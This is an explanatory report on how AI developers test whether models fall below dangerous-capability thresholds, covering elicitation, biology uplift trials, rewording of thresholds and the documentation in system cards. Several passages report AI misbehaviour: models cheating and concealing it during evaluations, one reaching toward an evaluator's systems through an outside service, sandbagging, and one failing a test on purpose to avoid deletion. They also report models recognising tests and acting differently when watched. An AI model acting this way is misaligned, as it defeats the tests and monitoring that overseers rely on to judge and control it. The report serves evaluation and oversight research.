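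METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed cheating and concealment in its own monitoring and told METR about them, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehavior, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

The evaluation was also limited as an independent check. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR understood that the teams were checking for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk if they depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

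Other testers have had the same trouble. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the counts as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some. AISI once accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert.

### Models that hold back

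A model can look more capable than it is by cheating on a test, or less capable by sandbagging. It can sandbag without scheming. A developer might train it to hide an ability, or accidentally leave the ability hidden after failing to remove dangerous knowledge. Training a model not to refuse can also fail, if it stops refusing openly but quietly continues to underperform.

Researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether investigators could catch sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five versions of an open model, Llama 3.3. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed honestly, but the team could give them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

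A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identifying all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

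Training was much better at removing the sandbagging than at detecting it. Both sandbagging models returned to full performance after fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a question from the test. Some honest models also improved, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a threshold decision, because the developer needs to know how high the score goes after training, not why it was low before.

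However, the method worked only with examples from the same test. Neither training the models on other tasks nor training them against refusals removed the sandbagging. So a developer needs at least one correct solution to the kind of task being tested, and for the most dangerous tasks this may be hard to obtain or unsafe to write down. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that develop sandbagging on their own. They also had too few models to estimate how often the method would work.

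Recent evidence suggests that frontier models may sandbag without being told to. At the end of 2025, AISI reported that models could underperform when prompted to, but it had no evidence yet that they attempted it spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. By November 2026, OpenAI had reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sandbagged on safety research, according to N8 Programs' *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (2026). That was research work rather than a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer can no longer assume that models sandbag only on request.

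To hide its abilities only during tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 80% of the time in AISI's testing, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who rely on what a model writes will therefore miss most cases in which it recognises a test. The problem may be getting broader. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

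It is less clear what models do when they suspect a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line stating that the task measured "agent behaviour" cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

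*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and true and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This may be compatible with peralice's result, since the added line also named what the task measured.

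If results depend on what a model believes a test is for, this is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capability, because their purpose is often obvious, as in a series of questions about making a virus more dangerous. But these three pieces of work concern behaviour, and a model that cheats less when watched has not necessarily hidden a skill. They show that test results can depend on what a model believes about the test, not that any frontier model has stayed below a capability threshold this way.

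### How much elicitation is enough

Testers can also get more out of a model than a real attacker could. A developer has specialists, unlimited access to the model and the ability to retrain it, while a typical criminal has a subscription and some free time. If the developer treats its own best result as the risk, it may put burdensome safeguards on a model that would have given real attackers little help. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises companies to match their elicitation to what the relevant attackers could realistically achieve, given their resources and alternatives. Testers should distinguish faults that are easy to fix, such as a poor prompt, from obstacles that would stop a real attacker.

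This is a sensible standard for a threshold about novices. For example, telling a model whether each answer is right may exaggerate how much it would help someone who can't check the answers. But the standard gives testers only limited reason to hold back. The gains in the study by Wei and colleagues cost less than $36, which almost anyone could afford. Some attackers are states, with more money and better data than the testers. And for automated AI research, the developer itself is likely to get the most out of the model, so the realistic level of effort is the highest the company can manage.

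Attackers' methods keep improving after a model is released, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends allowing for this improvement in the assessment or treating the result as valid only for a limited time. It also supports testing versions of the model that refuse fewer requests, because even attackers with few resources can get around ordinary safety training.

To show that its elicitation was sufficient, a developer must rule out explanations for a model's failure other than a lack of capability, whoever the attacker is, and research suggests what evidence would do this.

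| Possible reason for the failure | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Bad luck | Enough attempts to put a low upper limit on the success rate |
| Too little computing | Scores that stop rising well before the budget runs out |
| A poor prompt or scaffold | Similar scores from several well-tuned set-ups, and no easily fixed errors in the transcripts |
| Refusal | A version with its refusals removed that does attempt the task |
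| Sandbagging | Scores that stay low after training on correct solutions to the same kind of task |

Wei and colleagues ask testers, at a minimum, to keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and then to publish proof that it has. McFadyen and colleagues want scores reported for a range of amounts of computing. They caution that a score can also level off because of a time limit or a cap on the number of steps, so a plateau is convincing only if the testers have ruled these out.

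By this standard, none of the ten models in AISI's hacking tests had received enough elicitation, even at 50 million tokens per attempt. In that case, a developer can do more elicitation or rely on a margin between the measured score and the threshold. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for both elicitation that minimises the risk of sandbagging and safety margins that allow for the limits of the assessment. The margin has to be wide, because better elicitation can raise a score substantially. It nearly doubled Claude Sonnet 3.5's score in software repair. If a dangerous-capability test were equally sensitive to elicitation, a model that scored 60% of the threshold could already be capable of exceeding it.

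## Whether the tests cover the danger and what the threshold means

Even perfect elicitation only shows how well a model does the tasks that testers chose. For a finding of "below the threshold" to hold, those tasks must also cover the danger, and the threshold must be clear enough for people who see the same evidence to agree on which side a model falls. Biological weapons are a good example of both points because researchers have run large trials on them and much of the work of making one happens away from a computer.

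### From an idea to a weapon

Someone who wants to use a biological weapon has to choose an agent and plan the work, obtain materials and a laboratory, produce the agent, put it into a usable form and release it. A model that writes text can do much of the planning itself but can only advise on the physical steps.

| Step | Public tests that bear on it | What those tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
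| Choosing an agent and planning | Question sets, expert red-teaming, trials in which people draft plans | Whether the plan would work |
| Obtaining materials and a laboratory | Drafted plans, marginally | The acquisition itself |
| Producing the agent | Troubleshooting questions and a few laboratory trials with harmless organisms | Dangerous agents, and the whole process from start to finish |
| Preparing and releasing it | Drafted plans, at most | All of the physical work |

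Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined how eight developers tested for this danger. It classed about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's as benchmarks, meaning sets of closed questions that a computer can grade. Some benchmarks measure dangerous abilities much more directly than others. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory problems that are hard to look up, and expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Part of another benchmark, LAB-Bench, tests whether models can find errors that its designers planted in published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

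People who doubt that AI can help amateurs make such weapons usually argue that amateurs lack hands-on skill and would struggle to get a well-equipped laboratory without being noticed. Ho and Berg found that developers' tests barely addressed either obstacle. They also thought the doubters might be overstating both, since virologists do not single out hands-on skill as the main barrier and many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs but could not rule it out, so Anthropic's precautionary designation of Claude Opus 4 was largely justified.

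An untested step is a gap in the evidence, but it could also be the basis of a developer's best argument. Suppose, for illustration, that making a weapon takes five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is about 3%. If a model raises the chance at every step to 70%, the overall chance rises to about 17%, more than five times as high. But if one step has a 5% chance of success and the model doesn't help with it, the overall chance cannot exceed 5%, however much the model helps with the other four. A developer can therefore make a strong inability argument from a single hard step if it can show that every attacker has to take that step and that the model doesn't make it easier. In biology, the most likely candidates are the laboratory steps, which developers had hardly tested.

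A model may also contribute to the danger by more than one route. Specialised AI models can already predict protein structures or design molecules, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general-purpose agents make these tools usable by novices and let experts try far more designs. Agents could also help people remove the tools' safeguards. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can rebuild such a tool when its developer has published only part of the method. If they can, keeping a dangerous tool private protects less than its developer supposes. A test with questions only about laboratory work would not cover this route.

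### What happened when novices tried

The largest trial in a physical laboratory took place in the summer of 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone with a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a goal for each task, an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some irrelevant, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not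 know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with access to models (5.2%) and five of those without (6.6%) did so.

The models did seem to help with part of the work. In the group that had them, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

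This result does not rule out that the models could help would-be attackers. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Far fewer participants succeeded, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with access never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful. On the other hand, the trial provided the laboratory and supplies, which a real attacker would have to find. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

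The reason for the failures matters too, because a developer can fix bad advice more easily than poor laboratory skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks from the DNA task, which begins with choosing fragments and a method, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. The original analysis had recorded 56 people with models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

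The models had often given wrong advice about this choice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with poor prompts, so they expect a new trial could find a larger effect. A developer that cited the 2025 trial as evidence about a 2026 model would be relying on weaknesses that the newer model may not have. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) doubt the barrier itself, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

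Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to several models were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did even better, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and a few participants found some of the questions online. Even so, the contrast with the laboratory trial is striking, since both studies used models from about the same time.

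So in mid-2025, a developer that relied on computer-based tests would have overestimated how much its model helped novices in a laboratory, at least over eight weeks. The trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk, according to a post that one of its senior authors wrote for METR (2026). But it supports a negative finding only about novices using models of that generation.

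It is also hard to say how much danger a given result represents. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold effect. This is an informed guess, but a threshold needs some estimate like it to link a trial's results to harm.

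Ratios are a risky way to set a threshold because they depend on how well people do without the model. If 55% of novices can already grow cells, no model can raise that rate by a factor of more than about 1.8. Ho and Berg noticed a similar problem with Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, where the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet-only average of 25%, or 125%. No model could have reached that level unless scores could go above 100%, which the system card does not specify.

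### When every model passes the test

A benchmark can support a finding that a model is below a danger threshold only while models can still do badly on it. Developers used to reason that a model that did worse than experts on biology questions was unlikely to turn a novice into an expert. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Researchers call a test saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them.

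Ho and Berg point out that a model that does poorly on these questions probably adds little danger, but a model that does well may or may not be dangerous, because real laboratory work is so different from answering questions. In the earlier formula, a saturated test has a false alarm rate close to 100%. It flags harmless models as well as dangerous ones, so the developer learns almost nothing from the result.

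In 2025, Anthropic used two long virology tasks and took a score above 80% to mean that the danger was present. By the time it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, scores on such tasks ranged from 79% to 100% across models, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on that model's system card. Mythos Preview also scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the expert average. Anthropic accepted that the model had probably crossed its threshold for known weapons. It still had to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, and the old tests were little help with that.

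A developer whose test has saturated can accept that it cannot rule out the danger, or it can look for different evidence, such as results from a harder test. OpenAI has tried three harder tests that Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes as new to him. One asks the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another asks it to invent methods in computational biology and grades their originality. The third measures how much of a laboratory procedure the model can carry out in simulation. OpenAI calls all three exploratory. In November, the company also released a benchmark built on raw data from routine experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work because they use charts and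 images chosen for scientific papers.

Anthropic has come to rely more on people in its testing. For Mythos Preview, it ran trials in which participants wrote virology protocols and asked specialists to probe the model and rate how much it would help. Average scores in the protocol trial ranged from 27% without a model to 68% with Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants with Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to another page of the same notes, *Claude Mythos Preview*, the specialists' median rating was 2 out of 4, a level labelled "force multiplier", and none gave the top rating. Anthropic found that the model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold because it lacked original scientific reasoning, made overly elaborate plans and judged feasibility poorly.

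Those are sensible reasons, and specialists may notice weaknesses that a question set would miss. But expert opinion is harder to repeat and to compare across models than a benchmark score. The automated evidence on novel weapons was also thin. The contents list of Anthropic's system card shows automated "evaluations" for known weapons but only a single automated "evaluation" for novel ones. That test involved predicting what biological sequences do, and Mythos Preview performed nearly as well as leading human experts.

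Laboratory trials would be stronger evidence, but they take too long to fit between the end of training and a release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the 2025 trial. The co-author who wrote the METR post therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than those tests had indicated, the company would have been operating at a higher risk for some months, so he limits the proposal to models whose safeguards can still be tightened after release. Cost is a lesser obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million and he estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. A bigger problem is that a threshold about novel weapons concerns skilled teams, and researchers have not yet worked out how to run a trial with experts doing original research.

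A developer that replaces each test its models pass with a harder one can always find a test that the latest model fails, and so can always report a negative finding. The harder test may well be better, and the laboratory trial gave a good independent reason to think that biology benchmarks exaggerated the help novices would get. But without such a reason, a developer that drops a test once a model has passed it is treating evidence of danger as a defect in the test. It can guard against this by stating before testing what result would change its mind, as Anthropic did with the 50% and 80% marks for its virology tasks.

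The same thing has happened with tests of AI research ability. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic assessed a stronger internal model that it called Model 2 and had no plans to release. The company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The remaining evidence is mostly indirect, such as trends in overall capability and the views of Anthropic's own researchers, whom the company had surveyed when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

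### Help or substitution

As the tests become less decisive, more depends on exactly how the threshold is defined, which is especially awkward in biology. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, by the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio, argues that there is unlikely to be a single clear point at which models become dangerous in biology, because they help people to varying degrees with different steps. Any threshold is therefore partly a choice about how much help is too much, and a company can change that choice.

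A company may reword a threshold to clarify it or to move it. A change that only clarifies helps people agree on doubtful cases without reversing any clear ones. If a model that plainly crossed the old threshold would not cross the new one, the company has moved it. Moving a threshold can be right, since the original may have been badly placed. But it changes what "below the threshold" means, so readers comparing this year's finding with last year's need to know that the threshold moved.

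Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for novel weapons more than once. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. Until May 2026, the wording covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Since then, it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for human expertise, whose scarcity is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons.

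Anthropic's policy defines the threshold in terms of a realistic but well-funded team, with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to do work, from designing the weapon to releasing it, that would otherwise require one of the few hundred best specialists in the world. The comparison is with a world that has no AI better than the best models of 2023. The weapon must have the potential to cause a disaster at least comparable to COVID-19.

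The new wording is clearer in some ways, because it specifies who the attackers are, what they lack and what to compare them with. "Significantly help" could mean anything from saving a week of library research to supplying the crucial idea. Anthropic says it made the change because the new wording better tracks the threat it is worried about. If a shortage of top specialists is what prevents these weapons from being made, it makes sense to ask whether a model can take their place. The old wording might have covered any model that was good at biology.

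But substituting for a specialist is also a higher bar than helping a team. A model could halve the time a team needs, or prevent its worst mistakes, without replacing the specialist. The new wording also requires that the team manage the whole process, whereas significant help with one important step might have been enough under the old wording. A developer can now find that a model is below the threshold by pointing to any essential step at which it falls short of a specialist. In the five-step example, one step stuck at 5% would be enough for that finding.

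Anthropic's own findings show that the gap between the two standards may be wide. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic similarly said in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

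The models might still have fallen below the old threshold, which concerned novel weapons with catastrophic potential. A model could greatly help a skilled team without bringing such a weapon within reach. But under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to explain why significant uplift was not significant help, whereas now it can concede the uplift and still report that a model is below the threshold. The change therefore looks more like moving the threshold than clarifying it, and Anthropic itself describes it as a revision.

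In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new threshold is too narrow because it covers only whether AI can substitute for scarce expertise. For instance, a team that already has a specialist might use AI agents to search through many more designs. This would make the team more dangerous without replacing anyone, and it is the kind of help to experts that GovAI describes.

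The finding has practical consequences, though smaller than under the 2025 policy. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as able to help with known weapons and applies its ASL-3 protections to them. If it found that a model had crossed the novel-weapons threshold, it would have to extend protections at least that strong to a wider range of uses. It also recommends that a developer in this position show that even well-funded groups would be unlikely to get around the safeguards or steal the model, but it does not promise to do so itself. A negative finding means Anthropic does not yet have to extend its protections or explain how it measures up to that recommendation. The Next Web reports that the company also loosened biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026.

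### When AI research counts as automated

The threshold for automated AI research has changed even more. In 2025 there were two thresholds, one for replacing junior researchers and a higher one for speeding up AI progress. The 2026 policy has a single threshold that a model can cross in either of two ways.

| | 2025 policy | Policy since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing people | Can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost |
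| Speeding up progress | Causes a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling | AI capabilities improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend points to still faster progress |

Replacing a whole research staff is much harder than replacing its most junior member, so the lower threshold has gone, but the danger behind it remains. Anthropic's main worry at the lower threshold was that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company, and the 2026 policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

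"Double the rate" means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Double the rate would then be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year. Anthropic compares the rate with both the one it would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

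In July 2026, Anthropic resolved a doubt about its threshold by deciding that AI does not cross it by merely making up for slower progress from other sources. Suppose the yearly gain would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI, but AI's contribution brings it back up to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. But Anthropic wants to catch the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, in which each advance speeds up the next, and steady overall progress gives little reason to expect that. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

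The July change is closer to a true clarification. The company gave a reason that fits the threshold's purpose, and Mowshowitz, who criticised the new weapons wording, finds this one harder to parse but fine. However, the change resolves a plausible doubtful case in favour of "not crossed". The Next Web reported that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. The company judged that this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

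Much now depends on that estimate, including whether Anthropic's policy requires it to seek outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. But nobody can test for it the way they can test whether a model solves a hacking puzzle. Anthropic has to compare the pace of progress with what it would have been without AI, and the more its researchers rely on AI, the further back it has to look for a period that shows what the pace was without it. If Anthropic waits until it can observe a doubling, the acceleration will already have begun. The policy lets it act on a doubling it only expects, in which case its finding is a forecast.

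## How company reports document a negative finding

Outsiders cannot measure how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. They also can't repeat most other threshold tests, because the tests are often private and the model may not have been used outside the company. Whether they can check a below-threshold finding therefore depends on what the developer writes in its system card or risk report.

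### What a full record contains

To judge the finding, a reader needs:

1. the threat model: who might cause the harm, how, and which step each test stands in for
2. the result that would have counted as crossing the threshold, chosen before the test
3. the elicitation: which version of the model the testers used, with what tools, computing budget and number of attempts, and how they dealt with refusals
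4. the scores, with the number of questions and a margin of error
5. a human baseline, such as how well experts do on the same questions
6. contrary evidence, including outside results and disagreements among the company's own experts
7. the reasoning that leads from the scores to the verdict

Suppose a report says that a model scored 60% on a virology test and concludes that it is below the threshold. If virologists average 22% on the same questions, the score looks like evidence of danger. The company may still have a good reason for its conclusion, for instance that the test leaves out the hardest part of the work, but readers can't assess that reason unless the report includes it.

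### The STREAM comparison

The Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports (STREAM) covers most of this list. It is a published checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

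For most benchmarks, two analysts separately marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three authors then settled disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment. Some criteria are alternatives (for example, a test may have human or automated grading), so 23 are counted.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially met by at least one report, and 8 of those were fully met for at least one test. No report met the other 7. Reports usually met far fewer criteria for any single test. The o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one troubleshooting test but only 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any single test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

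The criteria that no company met included giving an example question, describing the elicitation in full, and stating what would falsify the company's conclusions. Anthropic had set pass marks for individual tests but did not say concretely what would have overturned its overall finding.

Omissions like these can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

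OpenAI's report on o3 gave the impression that the model had not improved on its predecessor, o1. Both scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with a single correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which required them to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version could probably no longer distinguish the two models.

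The comparison has limits. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and McCaslin helped create the standard. STREAM covers only benchmarks, so the comparison left out Anthropic's trial of weapon planning, an important part of its evidence on Claude Opus 4. Good documentation also does not guarantee that a test is sound.

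### Strong scores without an explanation

A simpler criticism of the same reports, published in June 2025, was that companies presented strong test results but rarely explained why these indicated safety. For example, OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and o3 matched or beat the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. OpenAI did not explain what still separated the model from the threshold.

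Google DeepMind's stated reason for its finding was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently or completely help with the key bottleneck stages. But inconsistent help might be enough for a patient attacker, and the company did not specify how much help would be too much. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, but this does not show that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold.

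The critic also objected to weak elicitation, most of which outsiders could not see. One visible case was Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, allowing the model one attempt. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72.

One reply was that strict standards for calling a model "dangerous" made sense because the tests of the time were short and self-contained. Real projects require a model to keep track of far more material for far longer, so a model could match experts on a test and still be of little use to an attacker. The 2025 laboratory trial later gave this some support. But the companies should have made this argument in their reports. It also implies that such tests provide little evidence of either danger or safety, so a developer needs other evidence before it can report that a model is below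 the threshold.

Another reply was that nobody has the authority to decide what counts as a good evaluation. That is true, but a company doesn't need anyone's agreement to explain how it interpreted its own results. Writing a few paragraphs of explanation also takes less money and staff time than better elicitation.

### What OpenAI's 2026 reports explain

OpenAI now documents negative findings much better in some risk categories. In July 2026 it found that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model spent several days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model found credible flaws and in some cases gained some control over the program, but it did not independently turn any of them into a complete working attack. OpenAI identified the main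 obstacle as the model's poor judgement about which leads to pursue and how to develop them.

OpenAI states this reasoning explicitly, so readers can disagree with it. The card also includes outside results that point towards danger. AISI found that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI noted that its simulated networks were smaller and simpler than real ones.

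OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model is below the Critical threshold in biology and below the High threshold in self-improvement. The table compares what the card's text provides for each of these negative findings.

| What a reader needs | Biology, below Critical | Self-improvement, below High |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Main obstacles named, detailed scenarios withheld | Debugging treated as a possible early sign of research ability |
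| Result that would count as crossing | A cut-off for each of four tests | A cut-off mentioned for one of five tests, without its value |
| Elicitation | Data and tools described; a version trained not to refuse on three tests | Hardware and time limits for some tests |
| Scores and uncertainty | A score for each test, no margins of error | One score, no margin of error; other results only in charts |
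| Human baseline | None; software or statistical baselines for two tests | Researchers took hours to days to fix the bugs; best human result on one test |
| Contrary evidence | Results and faults of two tests that OpenAI was retiring | Gains over the previous model |
| Reasoning | No score reached its cut-off | The debugging score was below its cut-off |

The biology finding is far easier to check. In one test, the model had to predict how mutations would change the function of a well-studied human protein. OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reasoned that because this task is more constrained than designing something new, a model that does badly on it may have limited ability at the dangerous task. An inability argument needs this kind of reasoning from a prerequisite. OpenAI based the cut-offs for three of the tests on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside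 experts, and admits that they were difficult to set.

The card also shows how much the treatment of refusals can affect a score. OpenAI uses a set of 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge as evidence on its lower biology threshold, High, with a cut-off of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%). When OpenAI counted refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%). The model had therefore avoided 16 questions, and correct answers to 10 of them would have brought it to the cut-off. A report that gave only the first score would have shown the model below the cut-off on this test. OpenAI gave both, and it treated Astra as High in biology because the model exceeded the cut-offs on three of the four tests for that level after this adjustment.

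OpenAI does not explain in the card why Astra did worse than a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of protein binding. Astra scored 0% on the test, which OpenAI was about to retire, and Sol scored 7.6%. A version trained not to refuse also scored 0%, so refusals do not explain the difference. OpenAI disclosed that some earlier versions of the model had learned from the name of a setting in the test that each puzzle had one correct answer. OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra could sandbag without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that it sandbagged on the biology tests, but a full record would explain why OpenAI thought it had not.

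OpenAI also describes its capability results as lower bounds, because better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more capability. However, a finding that a model is below a threshold needs an upper bound, or at least a stated margin.

### The GPT-6.2 finding on self-improvement

In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement but found its sibling model, Sol, below that threshold. Astra was OpenAI's first publicly released model at that level, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company for admitting it.

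The new system card is organised better than September's. OpenAI lists the evaluations it used to assess High capability separately from those it ran only for information, so readers can see which results counted. The part on safeguards also has a section on the threat model for self-improvement. In September, when no released model had crossed that threshold, the equivalent part covered only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

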